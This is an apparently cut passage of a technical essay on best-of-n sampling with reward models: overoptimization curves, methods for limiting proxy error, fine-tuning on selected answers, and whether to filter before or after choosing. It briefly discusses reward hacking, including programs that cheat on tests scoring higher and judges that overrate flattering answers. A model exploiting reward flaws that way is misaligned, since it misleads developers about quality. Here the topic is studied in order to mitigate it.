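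The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The term αd is the gain expected if scores are normally distributed, since the expected highest of n normal draws is roughly the square root of twice the KL divergence. The term βd² is the loss from selecting for error. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the loss is half of αd.

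On this curve, the gain falls to zero when d is twice its value at the peak, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaks at best-of-55, about 3 nats, the fitted gain reaches zero only at 12 nats, or more than 400,000 answers per prompt. A developer who goes somewhat past the peak therefore loses little quality but generates many useless answers.

Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models gained less from selection, although their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence. The constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, but the effect of the amount of training data was less clear. The gold model is itself a reward model, so any mistake it shares with its proxies counts as quality.

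Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, re-examined the role of training data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They also proved a limit on the expected gain in a simplified model where true quality is normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the gain is at most √(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))) standard deviations of quality, where p is the chance that a given answer is a suitable reply to a given prompt.

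The useful KL divergence is thus about log(pM). Since best-of-n has a KL divergence close to log n − 1, the largest useful n grows roughly in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. The gain at that n grows far more slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score and one based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. It does rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which fitted much worse.

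Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed a way to locate the peak. Raising n slightly shifts probability from answers below the e^(−1/n) score quantile to answers above it. At n = 16, this quantile is the 94th percentile. The peak is the n at which the quality gained above the quantile equals the quality lost below it. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this n from a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score.

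They tested the idea on 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt, using a proxy that agreed with true quality except among its highest-scoring answers, which it ranked in reverse. When only the top 5 per cent were reversed, best-of-n had already lost a noticeable amount of quality at n = 50. A softer rule, which picks among the n answers at random but favors high scores, did about 10 per cent better from n = 50 onward when well tuned. They then trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When quality rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak. For proxies that disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best policy was not to select at all.

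HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose answers are ranked from lowest to highest score, and the bottom 50 per cent are bad, the next 40 per cent are good, the next 9.9 per cent are bad, and the top 0.1 per cent are good. A single answer is good 40 per cent of the time. The highest-scoring of 3 answers is good 61 per cent of the time, the highest-scoring of 50 only 5 per cent, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 63 per cent. Quality has reversed twice, and an algorithm that looks for a single turning point could choose the worst n instead of the best. The theorem does hold if average quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. This is plausible for many reward models, but a developer should check by plotting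 quality against score.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A reward model is most likely to make large errors on answers unlike those it was trained on, and a large n gives such answers more chances to appear. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network's error is small on answers like those in its training data and larger on others, so it indicates how unfamiliar a new answer is. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no judgements of quality.

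Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 answers per problem with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and counted an answer as good if its final result was correct. They trained the penalty on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed, difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives percentage accuracy at the best n and then at n = 512.

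| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline. It moved a long, wrong answer that the reward model had ranked first out of 1,000 down to 996th, and a short, correct answer to another problem from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2 and 15.5 per cent over the reward model alone. The larger figure compares the best result with the penalty at any n to the reward model's result at n = 512. At n = 512 for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or 13 per cent. They also say that accuracy improves steadily with n, although it falls by 1.5 points from its peak.

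On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model, whose scores were evidently making the selection worse. Choosing the most familiar answer is safer than relying on a misleading score, but it can exclude unusually good answers from the training data, because those are unfamiliar too. A model also has little to learn from more of the typical answers it already writes.

### Shrinking the scores

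Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, quotes their advice to do this with Bayes' rule. With normal distributions, the developer moves each score towards the prompt's average, keeping only the share r of its distance from that average. A winning score of 2.50 becomes 1.25, which is correct on average. In Lambert's example, if half of the variance within prompts were error, the winners' average of 0.76 would shrink halfway towards the overall average of 0.51, to about 0.635.

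Shrinking the scores corrects the developer's estimate of the data without changing the data. If every answer's score is equally reliable, shrinking preserves their order and the same answer wins. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post makes this point and notes that the choice can change when some estimates are more certain than others. Suppose one answer scores 2.5 with a reliability of 0.5 and another scores 2.0 with a reliability of 0.8. Shrinking reduces the scores to 1.25 and 1.6, so the second answer wins. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) allows for such differences when estimating the effects of many experiments by using both a shared shrinkage factor and a separate one for each experiment.

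Shrinking scores towards the average can also change the winner when errors are heavy-tailed. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a large error than from extreme quality, so the best estimate of quality rises with the score up to a point and then falls back towards the average. Shrinking every score by the same proportion would not account for this.

To shrink scores correctly, the developer needs to know their reliability, r, which can't be worked out from the scores alone. A score variance of 2 could be half quality and half error, or almost all error. Scoring the same answers again doesn't help if the reward model gives the same score every time. The developer needs a separate measure of quality, such as expert ratings, for a sample of answers. In the normal case, r is then the slope of a line that predicts the ratings from the scores, fitted to answers within each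 prompt.

The choice of answers to rate matters when errors are rare but large. *How to post-train on a surrogate* considers a judge model that is accurate on nearly everything the original model writes but overrates a few rare outputs. If one answer in 1,000 is badly overrated, a random sample of 500 answers has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them, and the judge will look very accurate. But best-of-100 sampling will pick one of these answers for nearly 10 per cent of prompts, so a sample of 500 winners would include about 48. The paper proposes collecting ratings on outputs that a model trained against the judge might produce. In its experiments with clinical notes and with flattering answers, correcting the judge with these ratings reduced the problem, while correcting it with ratings of the original model's ordinary outputs did not.

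### Scoring the winner again

A developer can also have the winners scored by a second judge that had no part in choosing them. If its errors are independent of the first judge's and average zero, its scores for the winners are right on average. In the example with equal variances, the first judge would give the winners an average score of 2.50, and the second would give them 1.25. If the second judge is as noisy as the first, 400 winners are enough to estimate their average quality to within about 0.13, with 95 per cent confidence.

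It is hard to find a second judge whose errors are independent of the first's. Two reward models trained on the same human comparisons may both favor long or confident answers. If their errors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, the second judge's average score for the winners is 1.88, so using it removes only half of the overstatement. A test that works in a different way, such as running a program or asking an expert, is more likely than another reward model to make different mistakes.

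The second score also stops being unbiased once the developer uses it to select answers. Dropping the winners that the second judge rates poorly will probably improve the data, but the remaining answers will tend to be ones that the second judge overrated, so a third measurement is needed to estimate their quality.

If the developer can have both judges score all sixteen answers, averaging the two scores before choosing raises the winner's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.44, provided the judges' errors are independent. Scoring only the winner again requires one extra score per prompt instead of sixteen, but it doesn't change which answer is chosen.

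### Using a smaller n

Reducing n always makes the winning scores less extreme, but it improves the answers only if n was past the point where quality peaks. With normal, independent errors, quality keeps rising with n, so going from n = 16 to n = 4 lowers both the winner's quality and the amount its score overstates that quality from 1.25 to 0.73. In the example where 1 per cent of answers get huge scores, going from n = 100 to n = 22 raises the quality from 0.92 to 1.53.

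The developer therefore needs to measure true quality at several values of n. Stored batches allow this without new sampling, but someone must rate every answer that would win at any of those values. The value of n at which true quality peaks can also differ between prompts, so a single n may be too large for some and too small for others.

Choosing the n with the highest measured quality also means picking the maximum of several noisy estimates, so the measured quality at that n will tend to be too high. The accuracies at the best n in the table from Yu and colleagues are probably slightly too high for this reason, unlike those at n = 512, a value they fixed in advance. Measuring quality again on new prompts, at the chosen n only, removes the bias.

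## Training a model on its own best answers

Developers fine-tune a model on the answers selected by best-of-n sampling so that a single answer from the new model will be as good as the best of n from the old one. With unlimited data, the new model would match best-of-n sampling exactly, including every bias of the selection. In practice, a model trained on a real dataset usually falls short of best-of-n, and training can change its answers in ways that selection alone would not.

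### The target of fine-tuning

The loss on a training answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, and fine-tuning reduces the average loss. If the data contains many winners for one prompt, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the winners' frequencies. In the earlier example with three possible answers, a model trained on enough best-of-four winners would give the best answer 34.4 per cent of the time instead of 10. One sample from it would have the same distribution as the best of four samples from the original model.

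The average loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the model's own distribution. Before training starts, the model is the same one that wrote the candidates, so this excess is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or 1.84 nats for n = 16. Over an answer of 200 tokens (words or fragments of words), that is less than 0.01 nats per token. Selection therefore leaves only a weak signal in any one selected answer, and most of the loss comes from wording that had little to do with why the answer was chosen.

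The target also depends on how the developer produced the candidates. If they were sampled from the model at a high temperature, the target is the best of n more varied answers, and if they came from a different model, it is the best of n answers from that model.

### Why one winner per prompt is not enough

Most datasets contain only one winning answer for each prompt. The model with the lowest possible loss on such a dataset gives each of these answers a probability of 1, which means it has memorized them. Developers avoid this by stopping after a few passes through the data, but that leaves the model somewhere between its old behavior and memorization, which isn't the best-of-n distribution either.

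The model can learn what makes answers win in general only from patterns that recur across prompts. If winning answers tend to show their working, the model can learn to do the same on new questions. It learns little about the dates of other battles from an answer that won because it had the right date for one battle. Best-of-n sampling would still help with those other dates, because the developer could score several attempts at each new question.

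Random variation makes these patterns harder to learn. Training on one answer raises its probability and lowers the probability of others. If a developer trains on answers drawn at random from the model itself, the initial adjustments cancel on average. They don't cancel completely when the developer trains on best-of-n winners, and the remainder is the effect of selection. Each winner also adds a large random adjustment, so the effect shows up only over many examples.

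### Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early large-scale use of this kind of training. Meta trained five versions of its chat model with human feedback, V1 to V5. It used only rejection sampling until V4, then began applying PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to the model that rejection sampling had produced.

In each round, Meta sampled several answers to every prompt from its most recent model, scored them with its best reward model at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer. New human comparisons between rounds improved the reward model and expanded the set of prompts. Meta sampled only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the same selected answers. It left the effects of training them on a stronger model's best answers for later study.

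To estimate the possible gain, Meta plotted the highest and median rewards among up to 100 answers per prompt. The gap widened with the number of answers, as expected from order statistics. Meta measured the gap using the reward model's own scores, so it includes any overstatement from the winner's curse. Meta also had to keep readjusting the sampling temperature because the best value changed during training. For a model already trained with human feedback, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 answers.

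Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on answers from the version before. The models improved overall but got worse at some tasks. V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, which Meta noticed by reading its output rather than from a measured test. After V3, Meta added the top-scoring answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. Meta says this improved performance considerably and solved the problem, but gives no figures.

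*Llama 2* discusses the loss as a possible case of forgetting, in which new training overwrites an old skill. Selection could have produced the same symptom. If 30 per cent of a model's poems rhyme well, but the reward model places none of them in its top tenth and spreads them evenly over the rest, only about 6 per cent of best-of-16 winners will rhyme. A remark in the paper also suggests that each version started again from the base model. If so, training V3 could not have overwritten V2's parameters, and V3 could learn from V2 only through V2's winning answers. Adding older winners would help under either explanation, so the fact that it worked doesn't show which was right.

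Meta kept the basic method for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes typically sampling 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the latest chat model, or from whichever version was best at a particular skill, and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. In later rounds, Meta added instructions about tone, style and format before sampling, which changed the candidates the reward model chose from.

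### Learning from the worst answer too

Plain fine-tuning uses only the best of the n answers. Gui and colleagues proposed BoNBoN, a training method that also uses the worst. In the same paper, they proved that best-of-n has a nearly optimal win rate for its KL divergence.

For each pair, the method takes the change in the best answer's log-probability during training and subtracts the change for the worst answer. Under the best-of-n distribution, an answer at quantile u becomes n·u^(n−1) times as probable, so this gap is (n−1)(log u_best − log u_worst). On average, log u is −1/n for the best answer and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so the average gap is (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)).

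For n = 8 the gap is 18.15 nats, so the ratio of the best answer's probability to the worst's should grow by a factor of about 76 million. Raising the probability of the best answer accounts for only 1.2 nats of this, and lowering the probability of the worst accounts for the other 16.9. Training only on winners provides no direct examples of what to avoid.

BoNBoN's loss includes the squared difference between the model's actual gap and this target. With this term alone, a model can widen the gap by making both answers less probable, as long as the worst answer's probability falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. They therefore added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answer, weighted so that both terms contribute about equally.

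Gui and colleagues say that both terms have the best-of-n distribution as their target. This is true of the ordinary loss, but for the other term their theorem establishes only the average gap. Under best-of-n, the gap varies widely from pair to pair, and a squared loss counts that variation as error. With n = 8, the best-of-n distribution itself has an average squared error of about 74. A model that treated all answers in the top half alike, and made every answer in the bottom half 76 million times less probable relative to them, would have an average squared error of only about 2.6. Its error would be this low because the best and worst of eight answers fall in the same half in only one batch in 128, on average. How well BoNBoN imitates best-of-n therefore has to be measured in experiments.

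Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model ranked the answers and also determined the win rates against the starting model. Plain fine-tuning on the best of eight answers gave what they call "only marginal improvement". A BoNBoN model trained with n = 8 won about 85 per cent of comparisons in dialogue. In theory, best-of-8 sampling wins 88.9 per cent and best-of-6 wins 85.7 per cent. By this measure, one answer from the trained model did almost as well as the best of six from the starting model.

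The experiment shows that BoNBoN used the data far more efficiently than plain fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about whether people would prefer the answers, because the same reward model chose the training data and judged the results. In *Llama 2*, for example, Meta's models had a larger advantage over ChatGPT when Meta's own reward model was the judge than when GPT-4 was, although the latest version still won more than 60 per cent of the comparisons that GPT-4 judged.

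### BOND and variational best-of-n

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so a developer can try to match the best-of-n distribution by minimizing either the forward or the backward divergence. Plain fine-tuning minimizes the forward divergence, which is averaged over the winning answers. The backward divergence is averaged over the model's own answers. Suppose that half of the winners are brief and half are detailed. A model that gives only the brief winners has an infinite forward divergence, because it never produces the detailed ones, but its backward divergence is only log 2. Another model gives winning answers half the time, split evenly between brief and detailed, and answers that could never win the rest of the time. Its forward divergence is log 2 and its backward divergence is infinite.

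Forward KL therefore favors covering everything that winning answers do, even if the model also gives some bad answers, while backward KL favors avoiding bad answers, even if the model's answers become less varied. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) combined the two in *BOND*. They trained a summarization model to imitate best-of-8 sampling with forward KL only, backward KL only and an equal mixture. The mixture reduced both divergences and raised the reward about as much as backward KL alone, while forward KL alone lagged behind.

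To use backward KL, the developer needs to know how often an answer from the new model would beat one from the original model. Sessa and colleagues estimated this quantile by comparing the new answer with several from the original model. They also showed that best-of-n solves a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is essentially the logarithm of the quantile, with a KL penalty weighted by 1/(n−1). Moving an answer from the 10th to the 20th percentile raises this reward by 0.69, but moving it from the 80th to the 90th raises it by only 0.12. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad answers than to distinguish good ones from excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it harder for a model to exploit flaws in the reward model. Google used a version of BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

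In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), Amini, Vieira and colleagues used only backward KL and trained with PPO. They estimated quantiles from a fixed set of sampled answers before training, so they could raise n without generating more answers. In one experiment, they trained a small model, GPT-2, to write positive film reviews. They too found that plain fine-tuning on winners gave a poor balance between reward and KL divergence.

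They then compared their method with BoNBoN, PPO using an ordinary reward, and DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. For each method, they trained models of varying strength and found those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other trained model had a higher reward without a larger KL divergence. The table gives each method's share of the models on the front.

| Method | Share of front when measuring win rate | Share of front when measuring average reward |
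|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

BoNBoN did much worse here than in its own paper. This isn't a decisive ranking, because the tasks, models and settings differed, and a share of the front doesn't measure how far the other models were from it. Which of DPO and PPO ranks higher also depends on the measure. In both papers, plain fine-tuning on winners was a weak way to imitate best-of-n.

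Amini and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to new kinds of prompt. They trained summarization models only on Reddit posts about relationships, then tested them on posts about relationships and posts about other subjects. Results were mostly similar for the two groups of posts. This is encouraging, although all the prompts were Reddit posts that needed a short summary.

Sampling temperature made a larger difference in the same experiment. BoNBoN and DPO were competitive at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but at 0.75 and 1 their average rewards fell sharply, to near or below the starting model's. A low temperature favors a model's most probable answers, while a temperature of 1 samples from its full distribution. Training had apparently improved the most probable answers without making the whole distribution resemble the best-of-n distribution.

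### Changes in length and variety

A model that imitated best-of-n perfectly would write answers as long as the winners. In the earlier example, where answers averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, even a perfect correlation between score and length would raise the average for best-of-8 to only 271 words. If a trained model's answers become much longer than the winners in its data, the training method must have caused the rest of the increase.

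Gui and colleagues observed increases of that size when they tuned DPO and the related method IPO to reach win rates similar to BoNBoN's. Both methods nearly doubled the average length, while BoNBoN changed it little. Developers should therefore compare the trained model's answers with the winners as well as with the original model's answers, so they can tell how much of the change in length came from selection and how much training added.

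The same comparison works for variety. If a model has a million equally likely answers to a prompt, best-of-n selection makes two independent answers n²/(2n−1) times as likely to be identical. For n = 16, this raises the chance from 1 in a million to about 8 in a million. Selection can reduce variety much more in a particular trait if the reward model scores one version of it much higher, as in the example of the rhyming poems. Training can reduce variety further by making the model repeat the phrasing of the winners it has seen most often or, with backward KL, concentrate on a few kinds of winner.

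Finished chat models show limited variety. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms with 16 open models. The models had large vocabularies and could produce many rhymes, but they relied heavily on a few words, opening phrases and rhymes. The study compares finished models, so it can't show how much of this repetition came from best-of-n selection. It shows that a model may rarely use an ability it still has, which is another possible explanation for the weaker rhymes in Llama 2's V3.

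### The random-choice control

The control described earlier, a second model trained on one randomly chosen answer per prompt, isolates the effect of selection only if the two runs are otherwise identical, including in the number of training steps. The code accompanying Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* helps by generating and scoring the answers once and reusing them for both runs.

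Comparing a model trained on selected answers only with the original doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because training on randomly chosen answers can also change a model. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. If the developer samples training answers at a temperature of 0.5, about 69 per cent of them will be correct before any selection. A model that learns from random choices among these answers will appear to have improved by about nine percentage points when tested at a temperature of 1. A developer might also mistake the effects of a limit on answer length, or of repeated training on the same prompts, for the benefit of choosing the best answer.

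The difference between the original model and the control shows the effect of training on the model's own output, and the difference between the control and the selected model shows the effect of selection. Both effects can be small enough that chance matters. If two models each solve about 70 per cent of 1,000 test problems, a gap of up to four percentage points could be chance, although comparing the models problem by problem usually gives a more precise estimate. Repeating both runs, with new random choices for the control, shows how much the results vary between runs.

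Lambert's code includes a similar pair of runs for the variant that keeps the highest scores in the whole dataset. The control uses the same number of answers, drawn at random from all prompts. The two training sets can contain different prompts, so a difference between the models may reflect the mix of prompts as well as the quality of the answers.

A developer who suspects that winners help only because they are longer can add a third run, which trains on a random candidate about as long as the winner for each prompt. If this model does as well as the one trained on winners, the reward model has contributed little beyond a preference for length. An ordinary random-choice control would have helped to explain Llama 2's rhyming problem. If a model trained on random answers from V2 had rhymed as well as V2, selection would have been the likely cause, but if it had rhymed as badly as V3, Meta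 could have examined the training itself.

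## Filtering before or after choosing the best

A developer who scores answers and also runs a pass-or-fail check has to decide which to do first. In the earlier example, the top-scoring program for one of Lambert's prompts crashed. Filtering first replaced it with a lower-scoring program, while choosing the best first removed the prompt from the data. Over a whole dataset, the order affects the quality of the kept answers and the mix of prompts, and it can multiply the damage from a filter's mistakes.

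The calculation for one prompt uses its pass rate, a, and two score distributions. G(s) is the share of passing answers that score at most s, and H(s) is the corresponding share of failing answers. The density of G is g, so g(s) measures how common passing answers are near score s. Scores are continuous, so no two answers tie, and the n answers are independent.

### The two formulas

Under filter then choose, an answer with score s ends up in the data if it passes and no other passing answer scores higher. Any of the n answers could be the one that passes with score s, which gives n·a·g(s). Each of the other n−1 answers must either fail, with probability 1−a, or pass with a lower score, with probability a·G(s). The density of kept answers at score s is therefore

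n·a·g(s)·[1 − a + a·G(s)]^(n−1).

Under choose then filter, the other n−1 answers must all score lower, whether they pass or not. A failing answer with a lower score has probability (1−a)·H(s), so the density becomes

n·a·g(s)·[(1 − a)·H(s) + a·G(s)]^(n−1).

The formulas differ only in the factor H(s), which appears when the developer chooses the best answer before filtering. In that case, a failing answer can have the highest score, and the filter then rejects it and the prompt drops out. Filtering first removes failing answers before the choice, so their scores don't matter. Since H(s) is at most 1, choosing first never keeps more answers at any score than filtering first does.

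Neither density integrates to 1, because sometimes the developer keeps nothing. If the developer filters first, the total is 1 − (1−a)^n, the probability that at least one answer passes. If the developer chooses first, the total is the probability that the highest-scoring answer passes, which depends on both score distributions.

The first formula also follows from a general result about the highest of a random number of draws. Hao and Godbole (2014), in *Distribution of the Maximum and Minimum*, show that if the number of draws is k with probability p(k), the density of the highest is f(s) times the sum over k of k·F(s)^(k−1)·p(k), where F is the distribution of a single draw and f its density. When a developer filters first, the number of survivors is binomial, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Putting binomial probabilities and the distribution of passing scores into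 this expression gives the first formula. Hao and Godbole require at least one draw, whereas a filter can leave no survivors, which is why a probability of (1−a)^n is missing.

From the same n answers, filtering first keeps every answer that choosing first would keep. If the highest-scoring answer passes the filter, both orders keep it. If it fails, filtering first keeps the best of the answers that pass, if any do, while choosing first keeps nothing.

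### When the score and the filter are unrelated

The order of filtering and choosing may seem harmless if passing and failing answers have the same scores. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, an experiment with filtered code, had a pass rate of a = 0.72 and n = 10. The example here uses those values and assumes for now that every prompt has the same pass rate.

When G and H are equal, the choose-then-filter density is a times the ordinary best-of-n density. Choosing first therefore keeps 72 per cent of prompts, each with the best of all ten answers. Filtering first loses a prompt only if all ten answers fail, which happens about three times in a million, but each winner is the best of only the answers that pass, on average 7.2 of the ten.

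The winner is then about as good as the best of seven. Its mean quantile among passing answers is 0.874, compared with 0.875 for the best of exactly seven and 0.909 for the best of ten. If scores are normally distributed, the winner averages 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, the same as the best of exactly seven, while the best of ten averages 1.54. It therefore makes little difference here that the number of passing answers is random. For large samples, *On tail behaviour of k-th upper order statistics* (2015) proves that the highest values have the same limiting distribution for a binomial sample size as for a fixed one.

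Both datasets have the same answers for the 72 per cent of prompts that remain after choosing first. Filtering first also keeps answers for the other 28 per cent, where the top-scoring answer failed the filter. These answers are weaker, averaging 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, but still well above the model's ordinary output. Leaving them out raises the average score, so a developer who compared the datasets by that average would prefer the one made by choosing first, even though none of its answers are better.

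The comparison changes if pass rates vary between prompts. An average of 72 per cent could mean that the model always passes on 72 per cent of prompts and never passes on the rest. Filtering before or after choosing the best would then keep the same prompts and answers, because each prompt's answers would either all pass or all fail. The order matters only for prompts where the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

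### When failing answers score higher

Scores can also be higher for the answers that the filter is meant to remove. A reward model that gives confident writing higher scores may rank a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one, and a score based on a test suite can be higher for programs that cheat on the tests. Choosing the best answer before filtering is then very wasteful, because the filter discards many of the chosen answers.

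In the extreme case, every failing answer scores above every passing one. H(s) is then zero at every score a passing answer can have, and the choose-then-filter density reduces to a^n times the density of the best of n passing answers. The developer keeps a prompt only if all ten answers pass, which has probability 0.72^10, or 3.7 per cent. Filtering first still keeps nearly every prompt, and the distribution of the answers it selects doesn't change.

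The table shows results for choosing the best answer and then filtering, under four assumptions about how failing answers score. As before, the pass rate is 0.72 and each prompt has ten answers. The last row shows the result for filtering first, which is the same under all four assumptions.

| How failing answers score | Prompts kept | Kept answer's mean quantile among passing answers |
|---|---|---|
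| Always below passing answers | nearly 100% | 0.87 |
| The same as passing answers | 72% | 0.91 |
| Like the better of two passing answers | 58% | 0.92 |
| Always above passing answers | 3.7% | 0.91 |
| Any of these, if the developer filters first | nearly 100% | 0.87 |

In the third row, a failing answer beats a passing one two times out of three. A passing answer has to be unusually good to win, so the kept answers have a slightly higher mean quantile than in the second row. In the fourth row, a passing answer can never beat a failing one, so only prompts where all ten answers pass remain. The answer kept for each is an ordinary best of ten.

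The 3.7 per cent figure also depends on every prompt having the same pass rate. If pass rates vary between prompts but the average stays the same, a larger share survives, because prompts with high pass rates survive much more often. The survivors come mostly from those prompts.

In *GenoMorph*, Halder, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) filter before choosing the best samples. They train a language model to predict diseases from DNA sequences, and in the final stage they fine-tune it on its own reasoning traces, which contain written reasoning and a final prediction. They sample several traces for each case and discard any that reach the wrong disease or lack a valid structure with a final answer. Among the remaining traces, they prefer those in which the model did some of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out, and then the shortest. They state that they don't combine correctness and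 the other criteria into a single score.

The order matters here because a preference for short traces can easily favor failures. A trace that breaks off before giving an answer is usually shorter than a complete one. Suppose each of eight traces had an independent 94 per cent chance of passing, and every failing trace ranked above the passing ones. Choosing before filtering would lose 39 per cent of cases, because at least one of the eight traces would fail that often.

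Halder and colleagues report that the final stage, together with the method that adapts how much reasoning each case gets, raised their main accuracy measure from 0.941 to 0.973 and cut response time by nearly 60 per cent. The shorter training traces may have contributed to the faster responses. They define the dataset as having one selected trace for every case, but a case whose traces all fail has none to select. Filtering first prevents a high-ranking failure from displacing a correct trace, but it doesn't help when the model never produced a correct answer.

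### How the order changes the mix of prompts

Real prompts differ in difficulty, and the two orders weight easy and hard ones differently. Suppose a developer samples four answers to each of 500 easy prompts, where 10 per cent of answers fail, and 500 hard prompts, where 90 per cent fail. Suppose also that failing answers always outscore passing ones. The table shows how many training examples to expect.

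| Procedure | Examples from easy prompts | Examples from hard prompts | Hard prompts' share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every passing answer | 1,800 | 200 | 10% |
| Filter then choose | 500 | 172 | 25.6% |
| Choose then filter | 328 | 0.05 | 0.015% |
| Sample until one answer passes | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Keeping every passing answer weights each prompt by its pass rate, so easy prompts get nine times as many examples as hard ones. Filtering before choosing keeps at most one example per prompt, which gives hard prompts a larger share, although two-thirds of them have no passing answer among the four. Choosing before filtering keeps an example only if all four answers pass, and a hard prompt has a 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000, chance of that.

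If the score is unrelated to the filter, choosing then filtering keeps each prompt with probability a, so hard prompts make up 10 per cent of the data, as they do when the developer keeps every passing answer. If passing answers always score higher than failing ones, hard prompts make up 25.6 per cent in either order. A developer who chooses first can't predict the mix of prompts from pass rates alone, because it also depends on how failing answers score. With the same filter, hard prompts could make up a quarter of the data or almost none.

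When failing answers score higher, sampling more answers per prompt widens the gap between the two orders. With n = 16, the hard prompts' share rises to 45 per cent if filtering comes first, because most of them now have at least one passing answer. If choosing comes first, only 19 per cent of the easy prompts and almost none of the hard ones remain.

Filtering first also selects less strongly among answers to hard prompts. With four answers, a hard prompt that survives has 1.16 passing answers on average, so there is usually only one to choose from. The kept answer's mean quantile among passing answers is 0.53, against 0.78 for an easy prompt. The training data therefore contains strongly selected answers to easy prompts and nearly random passing answers to hard ones. For example, if clearer explanations score higher, the data will have unusually clear explanations for easy problems but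 ordinary ones for hard problems.

Sampling until an answer passes restores the original mix of hard and easy prompts, because every prompt eventually contributes one example. On average it takes ten answers for a hard prompt and 1.1 for an easy one, or about 5,600 for the thousand prompts, compared with 4,000 when n is fixed at four. But this method keeps the first passing answer, so the score doesn't affect which answer is chosen. To choose the best of four passing answers for every prompt, the developer would need about 22,000 answers. The method also never finishes on a prompt that the model can't solve, so developers set a limit on attempts.

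Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *CasualSynth* that limiting the number of attempts brings back part of the bias in synthetic records such as clinical notes. Their method draws a set of facts, such as a patient's diagnosis and temperature, from a causal model of the subject, and then has a language model write a text that states them. A verifier checks the text against the facts. If it finds a mismatch, the language model gets a description of the error and tries again, up to K attempts in total. They prove that each set of facts appears among the accepted records with probability proportional to its intended probability times its chance of success within K attempts. This matches the intended distribution only if the chance of success is the same for every set of facts. For independent attempts, that chance is 1 − (1−a)^K, the same weight that filtering before choosing gives a prompt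 when n = K.

On a patient-monitoring benchmark, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an acceptable text on the first attempt for 82 per cent of typical sets of facts but only 18 per cent of unusual ones. Within ten attempts, it succeeded for 99 per cent of typical sets and 88 per cent of unusual ones. If both kinds had been equally common at the start, unusual ones would have made up 18 per cent of the accepted records after one attempt and 47 per cent after ten.

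Cheng and colleagues credit the error messages for this improvement, but some of it comes from retrying. Ten independent attempts, each with an 18 per cent chance, would succeed 86 per cent of the time. The feedback may still have added more than two points, since plain retries would do worse than 86 per cent if some unusual cases were much harder than others. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ten attempts with feedback raised success on unusual cases from 5 to 58 per cent, while independent attempts would have reached at most 40. Cheng and colleagues also log every set of facts that fails all its attempts, so a user can see which cases are missing and give more weight to similar ones that survived.

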